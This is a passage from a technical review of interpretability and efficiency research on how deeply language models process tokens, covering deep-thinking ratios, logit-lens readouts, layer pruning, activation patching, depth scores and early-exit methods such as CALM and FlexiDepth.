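$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a distribution. Measured in bits, $D_l$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. A token settles at the first layer where $D_l$ is at most 0.5. If that layer is in roughly the deepest 15% of the network, Chen and colleagues call the token a deep-thinking token. In a 36-layer model, these tokens settle at layers 31 to 36. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in the answer that are deep-thinking tokens.

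A threshold of 0.5 bits is fairly loose, because a token can count as settled while a different answer is still more probable in the intermediate readout. If the model ends up practically certain of one token, an intermediate readout meets the threshold once it gives that token a probability of about 30%, even if a single rival has the other 70%.

The rule also ignores what happens after the first crossing. Take a token in a ten-layer model with these divergences, in bits:

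| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the final prediction | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Lowest value so far | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Highest value from here on | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues use the second row, the lowest value so far, to "enforce a strict notion of settling", but it has the opposite effect. The lowest value can never rise, so once the divergence dips to 0.45 at layer 6, the token counts as settled there even though the prediction moves away at layers 7 and 8. A rule that the prediction must stay close would use the third row, which first falls to 0.5 or below at layer 9. The deepest 15% of a ten-layer model starts at layer $\lceil 8.5 \rceil = 9$, so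 only the rule that uses the third row counts this token as deep-thinking.

The prediction depth that Baldock and colleagues defined for image classifiers in 2021 uses the stricter rule. It is unclear how often the choice of rule matters for language models, but the top answer in the readout at one layer is sometimes replaced at a later layer. Rathi examined tokens whose rank rose only in the last quarter of the network and found that the correct next word had ranked first at some layer in 27.8% of cases. The final layer's prediction was correct in only 13.9%, even with synonyms counted as correct.

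### What the link with accuracy shows

Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio on eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at three levels of reasoning effort; a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers; and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They sampled 25 answers to each question, sorted the answers into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups.

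Over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio's average correlation was 0.687. For answer length it was −0.594, meaning that longer answers were more often wrong, so a rule that prefers short answers would score 0.594. The best measure of confidence was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. It reached 0.605. On average, then, the ratio does better than signals that take much less computation, but not by a large margin.

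These are correlations between five averages, and averaging removes most of the scatter among individual answers. They also don't show the size of the effect. If the five groups were evenly spaced with accuracies of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74%, the correlation would be 1, the same as for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The individual correlations range from −0.657 to 0.976. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level, and only 12 of the 32 do. That threshold is a rough guide, because Chen and colleagues averaged their figures over 30 random seeds.

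The result also depends on the choice of distance. On AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the KL divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698. On HMMT 2025 it fell from 0.895 to 0.409. Chen and colleagues attribute this to KL being numerically unstable when early predictions are spread over many tokens. They may well be right, but a robust property of the model should be less sensitive to the choice of distance. A stricter threshold of 0.25 also weakened the trend in the one setting where they varied it.

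A low ratio may also partly indicate a long answer full of routine text. Chen and colleagues print two answers to the same geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. Despite its lower ratio, the wrong answer contains more deep-thinking tokens, about 3,850 compared with about 710. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the ratio predicts accuracy among answers of similar length.

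The most puzzling result is that the shortcut of voting only among the half of the answers with the highest ratios worked slightly better on AIME 2025 when the ratios came from just the first 50 tokens of each answer. Accuracy was 94.7% with those ratios, 94.0% with ratios from the whole answer, and 92.0 to 92.7% with ratios from openings of 100 to 2,000 tokens. Fifty tokens are hardly enough to start on a competition problem, and in both printed answers they only set out the geometry. The early ratio might reflect a good plan, or a style of writing that tends to go with correct answers. Neither explanation would mean that the ratio measures the effort that went into the solution.

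The differences are also small for a set of 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The baseline, voting among all the answers, scores 92.7% in one of the paper's tables and 90.0% in another.

### Being right and being hard

Even a perfect correlation with accuracy would not show that harder problems use more depth. Accuracy is itself a common measure of difficulty, because models get easy problems right more often. Groups with high ratios may contain more correct answers because they contain more answers to easy questions, which would mean that easier questions use more depth. Or the better attempts at any given question may have higher ratios. Voting among answers to the same question suggests at least some effect of the second kind. The correlations combine the two effects, and Chen and colleagues have no separate measure of how hard each problem is.

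In one comparison, they did change how much work the model does, by setting GPT-OSS-120B to a higher level of reasoning effort. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond went up, and its deep-thinking ratio went down. They suggest that the model moves computation from depth to length, producing more tokens so that each one needs less revision. That fits the idea of splitting a hard problem into many easy passes. The result also means that the ratio is a poor measure of total effort, and they warn that it may not be comparable between models or between settings of one model.

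Belrose and colleagues come closer to an independent measure of difficulty. They counted how many training steps a model needed to learn each example, which doesn't depend on whether its final answer is right. They found that predictions for examples that took many steps also tended to settle in later layers. But a model may learn an example late because it is rare or noisy, or because it requires a longer calculation, and only the longer calculation should need more layers.

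In *GDTR*, Cho, Kang and colleagues adapted settling depth to Evo 2 7B, a model that predicts DNA sequences one letter at a time. Splice sites, the places where cells cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene, settled about two layers earlier than their surroundings. They contain a short, nearly fixed pattern of letters, so they may be the genomic counterpart of function words. The pattern settled later when Cho and colleagues edited it, and 3.18 layers earlier when they kept it and shuffled the sequence around it. Shuffling removed context the model would normally have used, so earlier settling here accompanied a loss of useful information.

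## Removing and tracing the work of individual layers

An intermediate readout can show at which layer an answer becomes readable, but not which layers the answer depends on. To find that out, researchers have to interfere with the forward pass by removing a layer, blanking out one token's state, or copying a state from one run into another, and then measure what changes. The best-known evidence against adaptive depth use and the clearest evidence for it both come largely from such experiments.

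### Models with missing layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighbouring layers. The models typically kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, without retraining. Middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. But every model broke down without its first layer, which seems to work as an extension of the embedding.

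Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers. They compared the vectors entering and leaving each possible block, removed the block that changed the vectors' direction least, and repaired some of the damage with light fine-tuning. Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, could lose nearly half of them before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. Qwen models could lose only about 20% of their layers before the same happened. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, fell when any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues concluded that shallow layers probably store knowledge, while deeper ones are important for reasoning.

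That conclusion partly reflects how they chose the layers. A small change in a vector's direction can have a large effect if later layers amplify it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that layer 16 of the OLMo model changes its input very little, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. They then pruned Llama 3 8B according to the measured loss of accuracy. Accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, compared with 79% for the intact model, and accuracy on GSM8K fell only a little when they removed two layers.

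Hinostroza and colleagues also found that different tasks rely on different layers. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths instructions and by about 1% on a set of coding instructions. This finding does not show that some tasks rely on more layers than others.

The effect of removing layers also depends on the form of the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) describes removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and testing both on MMLU. The deep layers looked largely dispensable when the models only had to rank the answer options, but removing middle or deep layers caused large losses when the models had to write an answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in earlier pruning research, where models that lost 20–25% of their layers kept over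 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks but did not consistently hold up as well on GSM8K. A damaged model has many chances to make a mistake in a written solution, so a large loss there doesn't necessarily mean that any single token needs more layers.

Which layer appears redundant depends on the method. In one comparison in *No Free Swap* (2026), a measure of similarity between layers selected layer 7, while a swapping test selected layer 17. Choosing layer 17 did about a quarter as much damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that the choice of layers to prune also depends on the calibration set-up, and concludes that redundancy isn't a fixed property of the network.

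Most pruning studies remove the same layers for every input in a benchmark. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* instead chose layers for each input separately, and found that harder inputs more often needed an altered sequence of layers. This result follows partly from the method, because models get harder problems wrong more often, and when the ordinary pass gets a problem wrong, only an altered sequence can solve it.

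### Skipping a layer and measuring the others

Csordás and colleagues looked at what happens inside the network when a layer is missing. They ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B, ran it again with layer $s$ skipped, and compared what each later layer added to the residual stream. If $u_l$ is the update from layer $l$ in the intact run and $\bar{u}_l$ is its update in the altered run, the effect of skipping layer $s$ on layer $l$ is

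$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar{u}_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}.$$

The value is 0 if layer $l$ added exactly what it would have added anyway, and 1 if the change was as large as the layer's usual update. The measurement uses the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model may need some deep computations only rarely. Most of these experiments used ten random GSM8K examples.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the stack strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but changed the model's output probabilities about as much. The late layers evidently contribute to the prediction without using much of one another's output.

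To separate effects on the current prediction from effects on later ones, Csordás and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment. They skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only on the tokens after it. Apart from a few layers at the very top, the second half of the network barely affected the processing of later tokens, and its effect on their predictions was also small. Logit-lens readouts began to converge on the final prediction around the layer where these effects faded. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the current prediction and produces few intermediate results that later tokens can use.

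Some decline towards the top is unavoidable, because a layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in higher layers. Layers near the top have few layers above them, and the last layer has none, so it can't affect later tokens. But the number of higher layers falls gradually, so this limit doesn't explain a sharp drop around the middle.

Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. Qwen 3 32B behaved differently from the others. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier tokens, and a single layer, around layer 40 of 64, seemed to bring most of that information together. Its late layers still had little effect on later tokens.

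Another intervention, residual erasure, tests how long the model's answer depends on the information held at a particular token. It replaces the token's state after a given layer with an average state from many GSM8K tokens and leaves all other positions alone. If the answer changes, it still depended on information at that token; otherwise, the model had already moved the information elsewhere or never used it.

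In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, all tokens of an arithmetic question remained important until about the middle layers, and then their importance dropped. If the models solved the problem one step at a time, with each step in a later layer, the numbers for the last step should have stayed important until a later layer than the numbers for the first. On a two-step factual question, the pattern was less clear, but the second half of the layers again contributed little.

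This is good evidence against a strict sequence of one step per layer, at least for the few prompts tested. It is weaker evidence against combining steps in general, because a model that joins neighbouring steps in parallel, as in the doubling method for following a chain, could need all the numbers until about the same layer.

### The depth score

To compare many inputs, Csordás and colleagues condensed the layer-skipping results into a single number. If $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

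$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The following made-up importances for a three-layer model show what the score can detect.

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Harder, with more work in the last layer | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Harder, with more work in the first and last layers | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.00 |

For the easy input, the calculation is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/6 = 2$. The score rises if the extra work falls in the last layer, but stays at 2 if the work falls equally in the first and last layers, even though each of those layers becomes three times as important. The depth score measures how late the work happens on average and doesn't show how many layers share it.

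Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems labeled by difficulty, and MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require a known number of factual steps, or hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops, and measured each layer's importance by its effect on later tokens. The score stayed flat as problems got harder and as the number of hops increased. They found the same in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

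This version of the score measures only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out any work that a late layer does solely for the current prediction. If a model needs extra late layers to pick a difficult word, but their output doesn't affect later tokens, the score won't count those layers. Csordás and colleagues regard such work as refinement, but it could be part of finding the answer.

The score responds to some real differences in depth use. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models that start shallow and grow in stages, each time by copying layers into the middle of the stack. At 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, the grown models had higher depth scores than a conventionally trained one, most notably on maths, and they lost more accuracy when late layers were removed. On a variable-tracking test, the conventional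 model's readouts came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while those of the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. On maths word problems, models grown in two different ways scored 16.1% and 18.6%, against 13.8% for the conventional model.

How much of its depth a model uses therefore depends on its training as well as its number of layers. Csordás and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training models with 244 million parameters on arithmetic. Some were standard transformers, and others were MoEUTs, which share weights between layers. When tested with residual erasure, all of them used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, most clearly the MoEUTs. According to the plot captions, the standard transformer left its second half unused when it also had to learn to predict the questions, so any deepening in that model must have occurred in the first half. All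 the models also got one of the four worked examples wrong.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model had much less effect. Csordás and colleagues examined individual problems after Llama 3.2 3B had been trained on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, and found that the model still stopped needing the numbers at about the same layer. The largest effects over all tokens suggested that it used far more of its depth, but the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

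### Effective depth as a threshold

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* extends the negative result to the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues repeated several of the interventions, but they compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and the AIME 2024 competition problems using three measures that don't change the forward pass.

One of the three measures of effective depth is the layer at which the average cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. A negative value suggests that the layer is removing something already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that the layer is strengthening it. The other two measures use the logit lens. One is the layer at which the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its highest value, and the other is the first layer whose top five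 tokens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

The table gives the results for an instruction-tuned 7B model and a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Both have 28 layers, numbered from 0.

| Model and measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B instruct, cosine similarity | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 7B instruct, KL divergence | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 7B instruct, top-five overlap | 26 | 26 | 26 |
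| Distilled 1.5B, cosine similarity | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Distilled 1.5B, KL divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| Distilled 1.5B, top-five overlap | 23 | 23 | 24 |

The 7B model's results support the paper's conclusion that depth use doesn't increase steadily with difficulty. The distilled model's results show how fragile the measures are. Measured by KL divergence, this model finishes its substantial work at layer 1 on GSM8K, layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME, but the other two measures hardly change between these benchmarks.

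The threshold may cause the value of 1. If the divergence is exceptionally high at the first layer, it can drop below half that value at the next layer while the readout is still far from the final prediction. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two lens-based ones.

The cosine results also vary somewhat between datasets. In all four instruction-tuned models, effective depth is 3 to 5 layers greater on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but 1 to 3 layers smaller on AIME than on GSM8K, although AIME is much harder. The variation seems to reflect the difference between mathematical and everyday text more than difficulty.

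Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use "effective depth" differently, for a score based on how similar a model's states are at different layers. If the states at all $L$ layers were unrelated, the score would be $L$. In a residual stream they can't be, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Even if every layer's update were unrelated to the others, the score would only be $2L/(L+1)$, which is 1.94 for 32 layers and is always below 2. The models they tested with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding that such models use only one or two of their layers.

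### Tracing a word through a family story

Curth and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid vague difficulty labels and long answers. Each family story contains 2 to 10 relations and ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with a single token, such as "daughter". The answer therefore has to come from the forward pass that ends at the last word of the prompt. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length for the logit lens.

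The activation patching experiment used pairs of stories that differ in one word. If everyone in a story is a sibling, the answer might be "brother". Replacing one "brother" in the middle of the chain with "father" changes the correct answer to "uncle". The model ran on both versions, then ran on the altered story again with its state at one layer and one token replaced by the state from the original run. If the model returns to its original answer, that state carried the information that distinguishes the two stories.

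They measured this with a recovery score. Let $D$ be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}\right).$$

If $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, the recovery is $3/6$, or 50%.

Patching at two positions shows in which layers the information moves. A patch at the changed word works in the early layers, until attention has copied the word's information to other tokens, while a patch at the final token works only after the information has arrived there. In the layers between, neither patch works well, because the information is spread over other tokens or still being combined with other relations.

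The logit lens gave limited evidence of adaptive depth use in the larger pretrained models. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on shorter stories began to rise several layers before accuracy on longer ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths, but those models performed poorly on the task, so there was little successful reasoning to compare.

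In the patching experiments, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer when the story was longer. In longer stories made up only of siblings, it also reached the final token earlier on average, but this did not hold for stories with more varied relations. Curth and colleagues conclude that models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. For the sibling stories, it might be more accurate to say that the transfer started earlier, because its start and end both moved to earlier layers. Pretrained GPT-2 large was an exception, since the information left the changed word at about the same layer but reached the final token later. The patching samples were small, with at most 30 stories per setting, and included only stories in which the changed word altered the model's answer.

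They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, training only on each story's final word. They used either LoRA, a lighter method that trains small matrices added to the attention parts of the layers, or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The models learned to solve new stories of up to 10 hops with either method, but the two methods affected depth use differently.

After full fine-tuning, accuracy on longer stories rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. After LoRA fine-tuning, accuracy rose at similar layers for stories of all lengths. Patching showed that, with both methods, the models started mixing information earlier and finished later for longer chains. This is the study's clearest evidence that harder inputs use more layers. The fully fine-tuned models used far more of their layers for this mixing. Because every training story came with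 the same kind of question, the models could also start combining relations at tokens before the end of the story.

Full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general language ability. Curth and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia text using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For GPT-2 XL, perplexity was 14.2 before fine-tuning, 14.5 after LoRA and over 1,000 after full fine-tuning. But LoRA also raised the smallest Pythia model's perplexity above 1,000 when the training stories had up to 10 hops.

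The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that uses all its depth on the training stories has none left for longer ones. General damage from aggressive training could also explain the lower accuracy. The longer stories aren't a pure test of extra steps, because the generator fits them into three generations by adding siblings, which may create shortcuts.

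Transformers can learn to use more layers for longer chains, but the strongest example is a model that can do almost nothing else. An ordinary language model needs its early layers for all kinds of text, which may limit how much it can adapt them to one kind of problem.

Patching results can also support different explanations of what a state contributes. Biran and colleagues (2024) copied states from deep layers into shallower ones and found that models answered more multi-step questions correctly. One explanation is that the models had computed the intermediate fact too late for the remaining layers to use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that the copied state makes the final fact easier to recall, without the model having to carry out the steps in order.

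### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Csordás and colleagues found deeper processing of later steps in small models trained from scratch, and Curth and colleagues found it most clearly in models fine-tuned on a single task. The disagreement is about ordinary pretrained models, for which Curth and colleagues call their own evidence limited. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because their difficulty levels were too loose and their measures averaged over many tokens and were harder to interpret. They didn't test these explanations separately, but existing data are relevant to all three.

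Averaging over tokens can distort comparisons of depth use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, mildly disturbed either the early or the late third of a model's layers and scored its predictions three tokens ahead, on GSM8K solutions and on Wikipedia text. In Qwen2.5-7B, early layers seemed to matter more, relative to late layers, for the maths than for Wikipedia. But the whole effect came from blank spaces, which made up 8.1% of the tokens to predict in GSM8K and 2.5% in Wikipedia. Disturbing the late layers made the model predict a space at most positions in the maths text, which raised its score wherever a space was correct. Without the spaces, the effect changed from +0.025 to −0.025.

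If a few spaces can create a depth difference, a mixture of tokens could also hide one, though it is less clear that this happened in the depth studies. Curth and colleagues describe the depth score as an average over answer tokens, but Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over positions before averaging over layers. A maximum has a different weakness, because if every answer contains at least one token that depends heavily on late layers, the score can stay flat even if harder answers contain many more such tokens.

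Curth and colleagues also applied two of the older measures to their own stories: the relative size of each layer's update and its cosine similarity to the residual stream. In pretrained models, updates in some middle and late layers were slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over the whole prompt, but not at the final token alone. If averaging were the main problem, the difference should have been clearer at the final token.

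Imprecise difficulty labels could reasonably explain part of the negative evidence. HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, and the levels in MATH only approximate the number of steps a model needs. But MQuAKE questions are labeled by number of hops, and the depth score was flat there too. Small samples may also have contributed, because with 20 examples per level and a score based on maxima, one unusual prompt can shift the result, and a real difference of one or two layers would be easy to miss.

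The data best support the explanation that the studies measure different things and that the effect in pretrained models is small. On the same family stories, the older measures showed small differences for pretrained models, and these were inconsistent between model families. For the fine-tuned models, the cosine measure did show a clear difference between short and long chains. The older measures can therefore detect strong adaptive depth use but are unreliable when it is weak.

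The depth score can also misrepresent the pattern that patching found. If a model handles a longer chain by starting earlier, the average layer number goes down. If it also finishes later, the average may not change. Curth and colleagues didn't calculate the depth score for their stories, so it remains untested whether the score would be flat on inputs where patching shows a difference.

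## Stopping early and skipping layers in ordinary models

Skipping a single layer shows whether an answer depends on that layer when the others still run. To make models faster, engineers also end the forward pass early or skip many layers at once. Their experiments provide evidence about depth use, because a model that gives the same answer after a shorter pass could do without the removed layers for that input.

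This conclusion applies only to the removed layers as a group. In the four-layer example, the model still gives the right answer if it stops after layer 2, but gives the wrong answer if only layer 3 is removed.

### Deciding when to stop

An early-exit system has to determine whether a middle layer's prediction is ready to use before the final layer has produced one. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built an early example, CALM, in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. They used a version of Google's T5, in which an encoder processes the input and an 8-layer decoder generates the output. They first trained the model to predict the next token from every decoder layer, which made its middle layers better suited to early exit than those of an ordinary model.

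After each decoder layer, CALM calculates a confidence score and stops if the score reaches a threshold. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores:

- the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities, read from the current layer;
- the cosine similarity between the states after the current layer and the previous one, on the theory that a state that has stopped changing is finished;
- the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token matches the full model's.

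Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle, which stops at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. The oracle can't save any computation, because it needs the final prediction, but it shows how much a perfect rule could save. The table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token. For the three practical rules, they set the threshold so that the output would differ from the full model's by at most 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

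| Stopping rule | Summarising news | Translating | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two probabilities | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Similarity of successive states | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The exit layer evidently depends on the rule as well as the input. With the same model, task and tolerance, translation took 3.35 layers under one rule and 7.68 under another, while the right token usually ranked first after one or two. The encoder had already processed the whole input at full depth before those one or two layers ran, so the oracle's figures don't apply to models without a separate encoder.

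Exit depth can even depend on a token's position. An error near the start of a text can affect everything after it, so CALM can demand more confidence there. For a base threshold $\lambda$, the threshold at position $t$ of a text with at most $N$ tokens is

$$0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, the exit threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end. A late token may therefore exit sooner than an equally difficult early one.

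### The gaps that skipped layers leave

Stopping early at one token also affects the tokens that follow. At each layer, attention computes a key and a value for every earlier token from that token's state. The key determines how much weight the token receives, and the value carries the information it contributes. If a token exits after layer 3, it has no states from the layers above, so those layers have no keys or values for it when they process later tokens.

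CALM fills the gap by copying the exit state to the higher layers, each of which computes its own keys and values from it. With the oracle rule, this hardly affected the summaries, which scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with a reference text), compared with 38.32 for the full model. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02, because the format of keys and values differs between layers.

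*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) describes FlexiDepth, a system that skips individual layers in the upper half of Llama 3 8B Instruct but still computes keys and values for the tokens that skip. FlexiDepth solved 65.7% of GSM8K problems, while a version trained without those keys and values solved 36.6%.

Both CALM and FlexiDepth fill the gaps left by skipped layers with states that those layers never updated. Later tokens apparently need some information at each earlier position, and a state from a lower layer can often supply it. The need to fill these gaps therefore seems compatible with the finding by Csordás and colleagues that the second half of a Llama model has little effect on later tokens.

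The gaps also make failures harder to interpret. If a shortened pass gives the wrong token, that token may have needed more layers, or too little information may have been available from earlier tokens.

### Early exit in newer models

LayerSkip, introduced by Elhoushi and colleagues in 2024, trains a model for early exit by randomly dropping layers. According to *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), the model can then draft tokens from an intermediate layer and use the deeper layers to check them. Without that check, exiting at a fixed layer can sharply reduce accuracy on some tasks. When Luo and colleagues removed the last 4 of Llama 3 8B Instruct's 32 layers without checking the output, its score fell only from 67.3% to 65.9% on MMLU, but from 67.9% to 0.4% on GSM8K. As in the pruning studies, a large loss on written solutions doesn't mean that nearly every token needs the missing layers.

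Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked how suitable newer models are for early exit without special training. Their score rewards an exit layer for saving computation and for producing logits similar to the final ones. For an exit after layer $l$ of $L$, it is

$$A_l = \tilde{S}_l^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-l}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha},$$

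where $\tilde{S}_l$ is the cosine similarity between the two sets of logits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. A model's overall score is the average over all layers except the last.

The scale is less intuitive than it looks. With the two aims weighted equally, a 32-layer model would score about 0.67 if all its intermediate logits matched the final ones, and about 0.47 if they were unrelated to the final ones (a cosine similarity of 0).

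Wei and colleagues scored 19 models and ran an oracle test on six of them. The oracle stops at the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final layer's. They chose the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing no more than 5% accuracy.

| Model | Suitability score | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
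| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B, 0.18% is about one skipped layer per 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit is becoming less useful as models develop. The Llama family supports this, as do other recent models such as Gemma 3, which scored 0.42. But the Qwen scores rose from 0.36 to 0.51 over three generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, scored highest of all. The scores also predict the savings poorly. Qwen3 8B scored almost as high as Llama 2 7B, but the oracle could skip hardly any of Qwen3 8B's layers.

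Comparing versions of the same model gives better evidence that training reduces the opportunities for early exit. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers' logits became less similar to the final layer's as pretraining progressed. In Qwen3-4B, instruction tuning made the logits match the final layer's at a later layer. Training can also increase the opportunities for early exit, since the LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary version.

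Wei and colleagues' oracle sets an upper bound on the savings from early exit only for rules based on overall logit similarity, though they treat it as a bound on early exit in general. They always chose the most probable token and ran the full pass at every step, which left no missing states, so an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's, as CALM's does, would have reproduced every answer exactly. It could also have stopped earlier whenever the top token already matched but the other logits were still changing. The near-zero figures therefore don't show that almost every token in a modern model needs almost every layer.

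### Is exit depth a property of the input?

Wei and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from each of four datasets, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Similarity to the final layer rose in much the same way on all four. They conclude that exit patterns depend mostly on the model and only weakly on the workload. The oracle results support this conclusion, because the share of skipped layers varies more between models than between MMLU and GSM8K within any one model.

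An exit at layer 24 therefore means little unless we know where that model usually exits under the same rule. To learn something about an input, a researcher has to compare its exit layer with those of other inputs to the same model, ideally for tokens at similar positions.

But the individual token may still matter a lot even if workload has little effect. A maths solution and a piece of code both mix routine tokens with difficult ones, and their averages can agree even if the tokens within each differ widely, as determiners and nouns did in the Wikipedia passages that Gupta and colleagues tested. The workload comparison also covers only one model, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

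### Routers added to a finished model

Early exit skips only layers at the top of the stack. FlexiDepth can skip a layer and still run the ones above it, so each token can go through a different sequence of layers. Luo and colleagues left Llama's own weights unchanged and added two small trained components, a router and an adapter, to each of the upper 16 layers. The router computes a score between 0 and 1 from the token's state. If the score is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer as usual. Otherwise, it goes through the adapter, a feed-forward network with one sixteenth of the usual inner width.

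Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus a penalty for using layers. If $g_t^l$ is the router's score for token $t$ at layer $l$, the total loss over $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_l g_t^l\right)^2.$$

Because the penalty is quadratic, adding a layer raises the penalty more for a token that already uses many layers. The router can keep a token's layer count high only if the extra layers improve predictions enough to offset it.

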